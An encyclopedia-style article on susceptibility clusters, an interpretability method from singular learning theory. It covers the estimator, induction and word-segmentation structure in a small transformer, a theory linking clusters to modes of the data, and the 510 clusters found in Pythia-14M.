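# Susceptibility clusters in language models

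## What a susceptibility measures and what it first showed

Susceptibility clusters are groups of next-token predictions to which the parts of a language model respond in similar ways. They are studied in interpretability, the branch of machine learning concerned with how trained neural networks produce their outputs. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues reported 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, a small open language model with 14 million weights. The group works at Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a branch of statistics called singular learning theory to AI safety. Researchers there introduced the susceptibility, the measurement on which the clusters are based, in 2025 and tried it on a model with 3 million weights.

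A language model reads text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Given a context x, which is a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A context x and the token y that follows it form a token-context pair, written xy. The per-token loss ℓ_xy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to y, so the loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Training adjusts the weights to lower L, the average of this loss over the data. The models here are transformers, which use attention heads to relate tokens to one another. Each head carries information forward from selected positions in the context. A component is any subset of the weights that researchers study as a unit, and here it is usually one head.

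Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory starts from the fact that many nearby weight settings compute nearly the same function. In the toy loss (u + v)², for example, raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the data constrain only one of two directions. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how strongly the data constrain the weights. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ as ε goes to zero. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) explains that a model with d weights has λ = d/2 if the data constrain all of them, and that each free direction lowers λ. The toy loss has λ = 1/2, compared with 1 if both weights were fully constrained.

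Interpreting susceptibilities also requires assuming that the shape of the loss around the trained weights carries information about the model's internal structure. Elliott and Murfet (2026) openly take this for granted in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, a primer on the method. The assumption is reasonable, since changing the weights of a head that matters for some computation should raise the loss, but the shape of the loss alone is not enough to identify the computation.

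### From a change in the data to a covariance

The method never looks at the trained weights in isolation. It looks at a cloud of slightly perturbed copies of the model around them, which follow a probability distribution called the local posterior. If w₀ stands for the trained weights, the density at a nearby setting w is proportional to

exp( −nβ L(w) − (γ/2) |w − w₀|² ).

The first term favours settings with low loss, and the constant nβ sets how strongly. The second keeps the cloud close to w₀.

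For a component C, let φ_C be the rise in the overall loss, L(w) − L(w₀), when only the weights of C move and all the others stay at their trained values. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, then ask what happens to the average of φ_C if the pair xy becomes slightly more common in the data. The susceptibility is the first-order answer, divided by nβ, and it comes out as

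χ = −Cov[ φ_C , ℓ_xy − L ],

a covariance under the local posterior for the original, unchanged data.

We can learn the response to a change without making it. Putting more weight on xy adds a small multiple of ℓ_xy − L to the loss at every setting of the model's weights, which shifts probability toward settings that predict y relatively well. How far the average of φ_C moves therefore depends only on how φ_C and ℓ_xy − L vary together across draws, and we can measure that from the existing draws. Physicists call this the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, and use it to predict a magnet's response to a weak field from the fluctuations of its atoms with no field applied.

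A small invented example shows that both routes give the same χ. Suppose three equally likely draws have φ_C = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with ℓ_xy − L = −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The products average (−0.02 + 0 + 0.06)/3 ≈ 0.013, and the product of the two averages is 0.2 × 0 = 0, so the covariance is about 0.013 and χ ≈ −0.013. If the data change instead, a small upweighting of strength s multiplies the probabilities of the draws by 1 + 0.2s, 1 and 1 − 0.2s. The average of φ_C then moves from 0.2 to about 0.2 − 0.013s, so its change per unit of s is also about −0.013.

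A negative value means that changes to the head that hurt the model overall also tend to make y less likely after x. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the head supports the prediction, and call it expression. A positive value means that the harmful changes tend to make y more likely, as one would expect if the head normally works against y, and they call this suppression. They subtract each head's mean over all the pairs before reading the sign, so both labels are relative to that mean.

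Influence functions, an older tool, also estimate how a model would respond to a change in its data. The classical version inverts the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, but that inverse doesn't exist when the weights can move in some direction without changing the loss. A susceptibility is a covariance, so computing it requires no inverse, which is much of its appeal for the networks that singular learning theory describes.

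### Estimating it, and a term that all heads share

Nobody can compute the local posterior exactly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers sample from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of text, pulls them back toward w₀, and adds random Gaussian noise. Over many steps, the weights move through the region where the local posterior is concentrated. For the 3-million-weight model, Baker and colleagues ran four chains with 100 draws, at nβ = 30 and γ = 300. Researchers have not settled how far such draws should move the weights, and Ji and colleagues are among those who have raised doubts.

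The estimator has a detail that matters for reading the results. Each head gets a chain of its own, in which only that head's weights move. Alongside these runs one further chain in which all the weights move. Write g for ℓ_xy − L, E_C for an average over the head's own chain and E_all for an average over the unrestricted one. Baker and colleagues compute

χ̂ = −E_C[φ_C g] + E_C[φ_C] · E_all[g].

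An ordinary covariance would have E_C[g] at the end. Adding and subtracting that term gives

χ̂ = −Cov_C[φ_C, g] + E_C[φ_C] · ( E_all[g] − E_C[g] ).

So the estimate is the plain covariance plus a correction that contains E_all[g], which has one value per pair, shared by all heads. The correction can be large enough to change the estimate's sign. In the example above, if the unrestricted chain has an average g of 0.1, the correction is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the estimate goes from −0.013 to about +0.007. This turns expression into suppression before any standardization, even though the head's own three draws are unchanged.

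Elliott and Murfet derive the mixture from the definition rather than adopting it as a shortcut. The observable φ_C is restricted to the slice where the other weights stay fixed, but changing the data affects the posterior over all weights. Differentiating that posterior's normalizing constant introduces the unrestricted average, which they call the global baseline. The derivation also produces a scale factor for each component. The estimator omits this factor, but dividing each head's values by their standard deviation cancels it.

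That settles whether the formula is right, but not how to interpret its values. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from the algebra, not a result of either paper. E_all[g] varies from pair to pair, so standardizing each head's values does not remove it. Every head's susceptibilities contain the same profile over the pairs, scaled by that head's own E_C[φ_C]. This shared profile may be large, because moving all the weights at once presumably disturbs predictions more than moving one head does. The heads could then look alike partly because they share this profile. The simple reading of the sign relies on the covariance, so it would be less secure for whatever all heads have in common.

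### Word boundaries and induction in a 3-million-weight model

Baker and colleagues first applied the measurement to a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that make up much of an ordinary transformer. The model had been trained on a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. They chose this model because earlier studies had already worked out what several of its heads do, so they could check the new method's results against those findings. They presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

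The researchers sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and computed one susceptibility per head for each token in its context. These values form the susceptibility vector of that token-context pair. The researchers labelled the pairs with six patterns: the start of a word, a part of a word, the end of a word, spacing, a right delimiter such as a closing bracket, and the induction pattern. An induction pattern is a pair of tokens that repeats one seen earlier in the same context but is uncommon in general. Formally, the second token must follow the first at most 5% of the time in general text. For example, if a rare surname has followed "Dr" once in a document, it is a good guess after the next "Dr".

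Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, followed by the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The analysis ran separately for each layer.

| Component | Variance, first layer | Variance, second layer | Patterns that stand out | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word ends, induction patterns and right delimiters against word starts and spaces | All alike |
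| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word ends against induction patterns | Induction circuit against the rest |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Right delimiters | Known bracket heads, among others |

Baker and colleagues interpret the first component as word segmentation. The vocabulary had only 5,000 tokens, so the model had to assemble many words from fragments and would need to learn early where words end. The pattern in the data is clear, but it is less clear how much it reflects the individual heads, because they share a baseline. A trained model often predicts word ends and repeated pairs with confidence, so randomly disturbing the whole network should increase the loss more there than at the start of a new word, where predictions were already uncertain. Such a baseline would push word ends and induction patterns to the positive side, which is where they are. This is a guess, which could be tested by repeating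 the PCA on the plain covariance from the restricted chains. For their clusters, Gordon and colleagues subtract each pair's mean across heads after standardizing, which removes whatever is equal in all heads.

The second component is the stronger result, even though its percentages look small. It explains about 39% of the variance remaining after the first component in the first layer, and about 45% in the second. Its positive loadings are on the heads of the induction circuit, which predicts repeated pairs of tokens. In the idealized version of this circuit, a head in an early layer marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head in a later layer uses these marks to find what followed the current token last time. The heads with positive loadings were two previous-token heads, one current-token head and two induction heads. These heads lean toward expression on induction patterns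 and toward suppression on word ends, while the other heads do the opposite.

Earlier work had identified the circuit by other means, including scores for how strongly a head attends to the token after an earlier match, so Baker and colleagues recovered a known structure. The recovery is persuasive because it held in all four models they trained from different random seeds, even though the circuit occupies different heads in each. The match is somewhat loose, because the current-token head is not part of the idealized circuit and counts as a member only under the researchers' wider definition.

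The correspondence is less clear for the third component than for induction, as the paper acknowledges. The component has a marked loading on right delimiters, and ablation (removing a head's output) had linked three of the five heads with positive loadings to matching brackets. A fourth seems to specialize in verb-particle phrases and in some constructions that are brackets only in a loose sense.

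Averaging per-token susceptibilities should reproduce the response to a shift toward a whole dataset, up to a known factor of 10. In a check, the fitted slope was 9.79, with a correlation of 0.96. A token's susceptibility also depends on its context. For one head in the first layer, the values for the token "to" in scientific papers form two separate groups, positive when it is the English word and negative when it is part of the typesetting command for an arrow.

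The susceptibilities that Baker and colleagues compared with ablation had almost no correlation with the change in loss from removing the head. They reasonably conclude that the signal is not redundant with ablation. The result also means that a head's strong susceptibility for a prediction does not guarantee that removing the head would change that prediction much.

### Watching the structure form

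A finished model shows only the end state of training, so Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, computed the vectors at several points in training from saved copies of the same 3-million-weight model. They used 260,000 token-context pairs and plotted the 16-entry vectors in two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.

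The final map, nicknamed the rainbow serpent, is long and thin, with the token patterns in bands along it. Its length runs along the first principal component, whose share of the variance falls from 98.81% at step 900 to 95.19% at the end of training, roughly 50,000 steps in. The heads therefore respond almost identically early in training and become somewhat more distinct later.

Induction patterns account for much of the visible change. At step 9,000 they are mixed in with everything else, and by step 17,500 they have moved to one side and the body has thickened. Among induction tokens, the second component's share of the variance rises from 2.3% to 6.4% over that interval. Earlier measurements of the model's attention and of its ability to use repeated context showed that most of the growth of induction happened in the same period. The susceptibilities therefore tracked a known development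 at about the right time, which is less likely to be a coincidence than a plausible pattern in one finished model.

The maps also showed a group of spacing tokens, called the spacing fin, that sticks out from the body and that nobody had described before. It consists of pairs in which the context ends in spaces, tabs or line breaks and the next token is another of these. The preceding run of spacing tokens gets longer on average farther out along the fin, and the longest in the sample had 665. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has machinery, perhaps spread over many heads, for telling such tokens apart and counting them, but they do not explain how it would work. The response varies with the length of the run. Counting would produce this, but so might a growing certainty that another space is coming. All four seeds have a fin, but it separated from the body during training in only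 two. The tokenizer probably makes the fin more prominent because it leaves many spaces as separate tokens.

As Wang and colleagues note, UMAP plots are easy to over-interpret. The method does not preserve distances across the whole map, and it tends to show data as evenly dense even when they are not. Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours that the algorithm considers, from 15 up to the equivalent of 8,000, and disregarded any structure that did not appear in every version. They also plotted the average susceptibilities for each pattern over training, which does not depend on UMAP. The fin disappears in a plot of the first three principal components, so the information that separates it must lie in later components, each of which accounts for well under 1% of the variance.

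Some of the groupings are finer than the pattern labels. One streak of points contains capitalized words that start a sentence, such as "The", "While" and "These". Two other streaks contain "the", "to" and "and", which have similar susceptibility vectors despite their different grammatical roles.

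## Theory: why similar predictions should lie close together

Gordon and colleagues propose a theory of why some predictions, even of different tokens, should have similar susceptibility vectors. They start from a comparison with spectroscopy, in which chemists shine light on a substance and record which frequencies it absorbs. The atoms in a molecule vibrate together in patterns called normal modes, and each mode has its own frequency. The molecule absorbs strongly when the light matches one of these frequencies, and chemists can infer its bonds and shape from the resulting lines in the spectrum.

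For a language model, the probe is a small change to the data that makes one token-context pair more common, and the response is the pair's susceptibility vector. In the theory, the molecule's vibrations correspond to patterns in the data, also called modes, that explain why certain tokens follow certain contexts. A cluster corresponds to a spectral line. It forms when many probes produce much the same strong response because they share a mode.

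The comparison is inexact in two ways. Chemists can tune light to nearly a single frequency, but every token-context pair mixes many modes, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, the modes in this theory are properties of the data rather than the model, whereas a molecule's normal modes are properties of the molecule itself. A mode can therefore exist in the data without affecting the model, so the theory needs a separate quantity for how strongly the model responds to it.

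### Modes of the data

The definition of a mode comes from Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. Let q(x) be the probability of a context x, and q(y|x) the probability that y follows it. For contexts of a fixed length, the values of q(y|x) form a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this table as a sum of simpler ones:

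q(y|x) = Σ_α s_α v_α(x) u_α(y).

Each α labels a mode. Its context pattern v_α gives every context a weight, its continuation pattern u_α gives every token a weight, and its singular value s_α sets how much the mode contributes. Weights can be negative, so a mode often contrasts two kinds of context and the two kinds of continuation that go with them.

The continuation patterns have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. The same holds for the context patterns if each context x is weighted by its probability q(x), so that Σ_x q(x) v_α(x) v_β(x) is 1 when α = β and 0 otherwise. In practice, one multiplies each column of the table by √q(x), takes an ordinary SVD, and then divides the context weights by √q(x).

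In the simplest case, y always follows x and never follows anything else. The pair then forms a mode by itself, with singular value √q(x), which is 0.01 for a context with probability one in 10,000.

Chen and Murfet also looked for modes in the Pile by counting which tokens follow contexts of one to three tokens. For single tokens, the leading pattern is a comma, or less often a full stop, after tokens such as "Additionally" and "Similarly". Among two-token contexts, they found "to" after "in response" and "in order", and a closing bracket after an opening bracket and a Roman numeral. These patterns do not quite fit the definition of a mode, because the computation left out the factor √q(x). Without it, a token that occurs five times in the sample counts as much as one that occurs thousands of times. No singular value can exceed 1 when the factor is included, but the leading one here was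 33.89.

### From modes to susceptibilities

The next step is to describe a single token-context pair in terms of the modes. Gordon and colleagues define its propensity for the mode pair (α, β) as

s_αβ(xy) = v_α(x) u_β(y).

Chen and Murfet use "propensity" only for the case α = β, and divide by s_α. The diagonal propensities, those with α = β, add up to q(y|x) when each is multiplied by its singular value. The off-diagonal ones combine the context pattern of one mode with the continuation pattern of another. With enough extra patterns of singular value zero to complete both lists, there are exactly as many mode pairs as token-context pairs, and the propensities are then a new set of coordinates for the same data.

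For any setting w of the model's weights, the losses ℓ_xy(w) also form a table. Its component along a mode pair is

Φ_αβ(w) = Σ_x q(x) Σ_y v_α(x) u_β(y) ℓ_xy(w).

Because the patterns are orthonormal and complete, these components rebuild the table:

ℓ_xy(w) = Σ_αβ s_αβ(xy) Φ_αβ(w).

The average loss L(w) weights each ℓ_xy(w) by q(x) q(y|x). Replacing q(y|x) by its SVD gives

L(w) = Σ_α s_α Φ_αα(w).

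The susceptibility of a component C is −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L]. A covariance is linear, and the propensities do not depend on w, so they come out in front:

χ_xy = Σ_αβ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄.

Here χ_αβ is the vector with entries −Cov[φ_C, Φ_αβ], one for each component, and χ̄ = Σ_α s_α χ_αα is the same for every pair. The modes, singular values and propensities depend only on the data. The model enters through the responses χ_αβ, which do not depend on the pair xy. The estimator with the extra unrestricted chain is also linear in ℓ_xy − L, so its values decompose in the same way.

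Gordon and colleagues use this formula to explain clusters. If a group of pairs all have a large diagonal propensity s_αα for the same mode, and the model has a large response χ_αα to that mode, then the mode shifts all the pairs' susceptibility vectors in the same direction. Gordon and colleagues expect χ_αα to be near zero early in training and to grow as the model develops structure for the mode. Average susceptibilities for patterns such as induction did grow this way in the 3-million-weight model, but that supports the theory only if those hand-labelled patterns correspond to modes.

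The decomposition alone is not evidence for this explanation, because the same steps work for any complete set of orthonormal patterns. Only the formula for χ̄ would change. The reason to prefer modes is that a few of them are expected to account for most of the response to a typical pair.

### Two ways to continue after a full stop

A toy language in the paper illustrates modes. It has three equally likely contexts, and we can imagine each ending in a full stop. A capitalized word always follows the first and a newline always follows the second. Either can follow the third, here with equal probability. The first mode has singular value 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and gives equal weight to all three contexts and to both continuations. The second has singular value 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. It contrasts the first context with the second and capitalized words with newlines, and it gives the third context no weight.

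Gordon and colleagues do not compute the propensities, but these follow directly from the definitions. The context weights are (1, 1, 1) in the first mode and (1.22, −1.22, 0) in the second. The weights for the capitalized word and the newline are (0.71, 0.71) in the first mode and (0.71, −0.71) in the second. A third context pattern, (0.71, 0.71, −1.41), has singular value zero and completes the coordinates.

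| Context and continuation | s₁₁ | s₁₂ | s₂₁ | s₂₂ | s₃₁ | s₃₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, capitalized word | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second, newline | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Third, capitalized word | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Third, newline | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The first two rows have identical diagonal entries, s₁₁ = 0.71 and s₂₂ = 0.87. The newline case has a negative context weight and a negative continuation weight in the second mode, and their product is positive. Only off-diagonal terms can therefore separate the two susceptibility vectors, whose difference is

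√2 χ₁₂ + √3 χ₂₁ + χ₃₂.

χ₁₂ is the response to a general shift from newlines to capitalized words, whatever the context. χ₂₁ is the response to a shift from the second context to the first, whatever follows. Pythia-14M puts capitalized words and newlines after full stops into different clusters, which was the starting point for the toy language. In the toy language, however, shared diagonal propensities would predict one cluster rather than two.

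The exact tie depends on the example's symmetry. If a capitalized word follows the third context with probability 0.7, the diagonal entries become (1.16, 0.27) for the capitalized case and (0.21, 1.46) for the newline case, which are easy to tell apart. But off-diagonal terms still matter in general, because propensities are products and so s_αα s_ββ always equals s_αβ s_βα. A pair with two large diagonal entries must therefore also have at least one large off-diagonal entry between those modes, and the diagonal can dominate only if the pair involves essentially one mode. Gordon and colleagues list diagonal dominance among the conditions under which the decomposition is useful, but they have not checked how often it holds in real text.

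### What "similar reasons" can mean

The theory's central claim is that if y follows x for reasons similar to those for which y' follows x', the two pairs have similar propensities and therefore similar susceptibility vectors. The step from similar reasons to similar propensities cannot be right when propensities are taken over all modes.

To see why, represent the pair xy by a table that has the value 1/q(x) at that pair and zero everywhere else. Its component along (α, β) is q(x) · (1/q(x)) · v_α(x) u_β(y), which is exactly the propensity s_αβ(xy). Its squared length is q(x) · (1/q(x))² = 1/q(x). The tables for two distinct pairs are nonzero in different places, so they are orthogonal, and by Pythagoras their squared distance is

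1/q(x) + 1/q(x').

Changing to mode coordinates leaves distances unchanged, so in the toy language any two rows are a squared distance of 3 + 3 = 6 apart, however similar their predictions seem. Long contexts have tiny probabilities, so the distances between their rows are very large.

"Similar reasons" can therefore only mean reasons that are similar on the modes the model responds to. Any remaining differences must fall on mode pairs for which χ_αβ is close to zero, or cancel out. Gordon and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe pairs that agree on all modes up to some cutoff and differ only beyond it. But the cutoff depends on the model, so the relevant similarity depends on the model as well as the data. The explanation also risks being circular. Without an independent way to find the cutoff, one could explain any two nearby vectors by saying that the model does not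 respond to whatever distinguishes them.

The idea works well in one idealized case, where 100 equally likely contexts with a total probability of 0.01 are all followed by the same token, which occurs nowhere else. Chen and Murfet call this a collective bigram, and it forms a single mode. Each of the 100 context-token pairs has a propensity of 10 for that mode, which contributes 100 to a squared length of 10,000. The other 9,900 lies in context patterns with singular value zero, which distinguish the contexts but do not help predict the next token. If the model handles all 100 contexts in the same way, so that their losses rise and fall together, it does not respond to those patterns and the susceptibility vectors coincide. If it relies on different heads for different contexts, the vectors can differ even though the pattern in the data is the same.

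A theorem by Chen and Murfet gives some independent reason to expect models to ignore small modes. It bounds how much estimates of the local learning coefficient can change when small modes are removed from the data. Chen and Murfet assume that those modes have little effect on the gradient of the loss, which roughly means that the model can barely learn them, and that the loss does not curve too sharply. With the sampling settings they cite for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the limit on the curvature is 30. An estimate for a much smaller image classifier was 150, and they found no estimates for large transformers. The theorem concerns the learning coefficient rather than susceptibility vectors, so it makes a cutoff plausible but does not determine where it lies for Pythia-14M.

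### From a cluster back to a mode

The converse inference, from nearby vectors to a shared mode, is even weaker. Gordon and colleagues measured 32 components in Pythia-14M, so each susceptibility vector has 32 entries. The vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, which allows up to 50,304 modes with nonzero singular values for each context length, and many more mode pairs. At most 32 of the response vectors χ_αβ can be linearly independent. Quite different combinations of modes can therefore give nearby or even identical vectors, so a cluster could contain pairs with no dominant mode in common.

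Checking this would require knowing the modes of the real data. Most long contexts occur only once even in a large collection of text, so counting cannot reliably estimate q(y|x) for them. Gordon and colleagues note that the full conditional distribution is unknown, and "hypothesize that clusters correspond to dominant modes".

The decomposition is an identity that holds for every token-context pair, whether or not the vectors form clusters. It therefore does not prove that modes of the data give rise to the clusters, although Elliott and Murfet treat it as proof in their primer.

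The primer also uses "modes" in a second sense, for those obtained from the SVD of the susceptibility matrix, which has a row for each component and a column for each token-context pair. Researchers can compute them, and *Patterning* (2026) uses the same linear response in reverse to choose training data. But these modes come from the model's responses, so a match between them and the clusters would not show that either corresponds to a mode of the data.

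A synthetic language with known probabilities would allow a more direct test. Researchers could compute its modes exactly, train a small model on it, and see whether pairs that share a dominant mode end up in the same cluster.

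## Observation: the clusters found in Pythia-14M

Pythia-14M is the smallest of the Pythia models, a family of open transformers trained on the Pile. Gordon and colleagues drew 60,000 token-context pairs from each of 13 subsets of the Pile, 780,000 in all. The subsets include web pages, Wikipedia, computer code, court opinions, patents, biomedical papers, emails from the energy company Enron, and DM Mathematics, which contains maths problems generated by an algorithm. Because each subset contributes the same number of pairs, narrow sources such as patents have as much weight as general web text, and this affects which clusters appear.

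The paper describes each of the 32 components as an attention head, but Pythia-14M has only 24 heads, four in each of its six layers. The other eight components are probably the six multilayer perceptrons and the two matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Counting this way also gives the number the paper lists for each of five larger Pythia models.

As in the 3-million-weight model, the estimates come from four chains of 100 draws with γ = 300. The constant nβ is 3 instead of 30, so the loss has less influence on where the chains go. Gordon and colleagues left 55 steps between draws and used a step size of 0.00001, batches of 16, and a preconditioner, which scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients. The run took at most five days on 16 GPUs.

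### From vectors to a graph

Raw susceptibilities are poor for measuring distance, because some components have much larger values than others and most of them rise and fall together. Gordon and colleagues therefore put the values in a table, with a row for each pair and a column for each component, and standardize each column to mean zero and variance one so that the components are on the same scale.

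Gordon and colleagues then subtract each row's mean from its entries. With three columns, for example, the rows (2, 3, 4) and (7, 8, 9) both become (−1, 0, 1). Without this step, distances would mostly reflect how high or low a pair's values are overall, since the first principal component accounts for 71% of the variance. They call the subtraction equivalent to removing that component, which is exactly true only if all 32 columns have equal loadings on it.

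Each pair becomes a node in a graph, with edges to its 45 nearest neighbours. The edge between nodes a and b has the weight

exp( −|a − b|² / (σ_a σ_b) ),

where σ_a is the distance from a to its 45th neighbour. If σ_a and σ_b are equal, an edge of that length has weight 0.37, and one half as long has weight 0.78. Because σ is larger where points are sparse, nodes there still have reasonably strong connections.

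Conductance measures how well a set of nodes is separated from the rest of the graph. A node's degree is the total weight of its edges, and the conductance of a set S is

(weight of the edges leaving S) / (total degree of the nodes in S).

For a set with more than half of the graph's total degree, the denominator is the total degree of the remaining nodes instead.

Suppose four nodes are all connected to one another by edges of weight 1, and two of them each have one further edge to a node outside the group. The six internal edges count twice, once for each end, so the total degree is 12 + 2 = 14 and the conductance is 2/14 ≈ 0.14. The two nodes without outside edges, taken as a set on their own, have a total degree of 6 and four edges leading out of the set, so their conductance is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. Cutting a natural group in half therefore raises the conductance. A small random set in a large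 graph has a conductance close to 1 because almost all of its neighbours are outside it.

### Searching for clusters

Nobody could compare every possible set of nodes, so Gordon and colleagues adapt a local search that Andersen, Chung and Lang published in 2009. It begins with a pool containing all the nodes and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random node from the pool as the seed.
2. Rank nodes by personalized PageRank. This is the share of time that a random walk along the edges spends at each node if, at every step, it has a probability of 0.001 of jumping back to the seed. The computation is approximate and gives a nonzero rank to only about 10,000 nodes.
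3. Compute the conductance of the top-ranked node, then of the top two, the top three and so on, and keep the set with the lowest value.
4. If this set contains over 99% of the ranked nodes, reject it and take all the ranked nodes out of the pool. If it has fewer than 20 nodes, take out only the seed.
5. Otherwise, record the set as a cluster and take its nodes out of the pool.

The search ends when fewer than 0.1% of the nodes remain in the pool. The 99% rule handles the dense main body of points. In a region of roughly even density, the ranked nodes form a ball around the seed. A larger ball has proportionally less boundary, so the best set is nearly everything the walk has reached. Early seeds mostly fall in the main body. Once its nodes have left the pool, later seeds fall in the smaller structures around it.

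The paper's limitations section mentions a conductance threshold, and its main text describes the rejected pieces of the main body as having too high a conductance, but neither the published algorithm nor its table of settings contains a threshold. As written, the search would accept a set of 20 nodes with a conductance of 0.9 if no other set in the ranking did better. The approximation in step 2 also limits clusters to roughly 10,000 members, so the search cannot find a larger group as a single cluster.

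The clusters may also overlap. Clustered nodes leave the pool of seeds but stay in the graph, so a later walk could add them to a second cluster. Gordon and colleagues nevertheless write that each pair belongs to exactly one cluster. If so, 510 clusters with a mean size of 976 contain about 498,000 pairs, or 64% of the sample. If some clusters overlap, the coverage is lower.

Many pairs therefore have no cluster. For example, the search found no cluster for full stops at the end of ordinary sentences, although they form a visible group on the paper's UMAP plot. The plot also uses vectors without the row centring, so its shapes need not match the clusters.

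Gordon and colleagues found the results robust to reasonable changes in the settings, but they give no figures. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), which perturbs the optimizer instead of the data, points out that the susceptibility framework does not address whether a response is reproducible. One direct check of the clusters would be to run new chains, repeat the search with new seeds, and count how many of the 510 reappear.

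### What the clusters contain

Gordon and colleagues number the clusters from C1 to C510 and sort most of them into five kinds.

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Grammar | "'m" and "'ve" after "I" (C238); "by" after a past participle (C41); "However" and "Therefore" at the start of a sentence (C280) |
| Mathematics | The exponent 2 (C353); "True" or "False" as an answer (C250); digits after a minus sign (C252) |
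| Code | `if (` at the start of a conditional (C97); `://` in web addresses (C195); the keyword "return" (C324) |
| Formatting | Indentation by eight spaces (C17); paragraph breaks (C22); the comma in lists of Enron email addresses (C154) |
| Fixed phrases | "States" after "United" (C373); "on" after "based" (C99); "lot" after "a" (C146) |

The fixed phrases, which make up roughly 40 clusters, most closely match the simplest mode in the theory, where one token always follows a given context. Gordon and colleagues describe the continuations in these phrases as highly deterministic, which fits "United States" much better than "a lot" or "I think", since many other words can follow "a" and "I".

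The catalogue's categories are loose. It lists C81 under mathematics, C95 under formatting and C349 under code, though all three clusters consist of opening parentheses after function names in DM Mathematics.

The 510 clusters do not each correspond to a distinct pattern. There are two clusters for "with" after "associated" (C346, C355), two for "States" after "United" (C373, C447) and two for indentation by 24 spaces in biomedical papers (C206, C482). The model may separate these by something the labels miss, or the clusters may overlap. The total also depends on the choice of data. More than 100 of the labels name DM Mathematics, which supplied one thirteenth of the pairs. Its problems have very repetitive wording, so it is unsurprising that they form many tight clusters. A sample with less DM Mathematics would presumably give a different total.

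Most of the patterns are simple. Gordon and colleagues contrast low-level clusters, which involve a specific token in a specific position, with more abstract ones, such as comparison words or superlatives, but say that even their most abstract examples "are still quite low-level". The average entropy of the tokens in a cluster is 1.23, which is equivalent to a little over two equally common tokens if the unit is bits, or between three and four if it is nats. A typical cluster therefore has little variety in y. Predicting the tokens in a few clusters seems to require more context than the last few tokens. C465, for instance, contains line breaks in legal text wrapped to a fixed width, which a model could predict well only by keeping some track of line length.

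Neither the taxonomy nor the full list of labels includes an induction cluster, although Baker and colleagues had separated the heads of the induction circuit in the smaller model. Its absence is weak evidence that Pythia-14M lacks one. The earlier occurrence in an induction pattern may be hundreds of tokens back, where someone labelling short excerpts would not see it. The pairs might also be in the main body, or spread over clusters defined by the predicted token. Gordon and colleagues had already marked induction patterns to colour their plot, so they could have counted them in each cluster, but they report no such count.

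### Splitting and joining tokens

If susceptibilities reflect how the model makes a prediction, the same token should appear in different clusters when it has different roles. Gordon and colleagues find many such cases. The asterisk is in C15 and C57 when it means multiplication and in C504 when it marks italics. The token "00" is in C389 when it gives the minutes of a time and in C65 when it is part of a hexadecimal number.

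They take such splits as a sign of distinct computational mechanisms. The asterisk is weak evidence for that, because it appears as a multiplication sign mostly in maths problems and as an italics marker mostly in academic prose. The clusters could therefore reflect the type of document as much as the role of the token. C15 is also broader than the example implies, since its full label includes formatting tokens.

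Quotation marks are a better test, because opening and closing marks occur in the same prose. Opening marks are in C168 and C174, and closing marks are in C69, C182, C372 and C469. The dollar signs that surround formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX are also split, with opening signs in C49 and closing signs in C68. Document type cannot easily explain either split, but a difference in predictability might, since a closing mark is easier to predict once a quotation is open. Centring the rows removes that difference only where it affects all components equally.

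Different tokens with the same role should also fall in the same cluster. C63 groups "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, although its label also includes "is". C182 contains several forms of the closing quotation mark, some fused with a comma or a full stop. C58 contains the variable names h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign, and Gordon and colleagues write that the model treats them as computationally equivalent.

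The full catalogue weakens that last claim. After the same sign, s and t share one cluster (C51) and z has another (C219), which we would not expect if the model treated all variable names alike. Exponents also have separate clusters for 3 (C492), 3 or 4 (C459), and 4 to 7 (C143). The vectors therefore seem to reflect both a token's role and its identity.

### Following an HTML tag

Some clusters correspond to successive positions in a larger structure. Take a link in HTML, the markup language of web pages:

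`<a href="page.html">text</a>`

Its pieces match clusters in order:

| Piece | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Opening bracket `<` | C18, C151, C242, C506 |
| Tag name, such as `a` or `div` | C149, C377, C426 |
| Attribute `href` | C197 |
| `="` | C251 |
| `>` at the end of the opening tag | C52, C56, C170 |
| `</` | C190, C266 |
| Tag name in the closing tag | C217 |
| Final `>` | C52, C170, C244 |

Gordon and colleagues call these "linked clusters". They imagine a connection from one cluster to another if contexts in the second often contain a pair from the first. For example, a model needs to detect that a tag is open to predict `</`, and to identify which tag is open to predict the name that comes next. The modes in the theory apply to contexts of a fixed length, so the links are meant to connect modes for contexts of different lengths.

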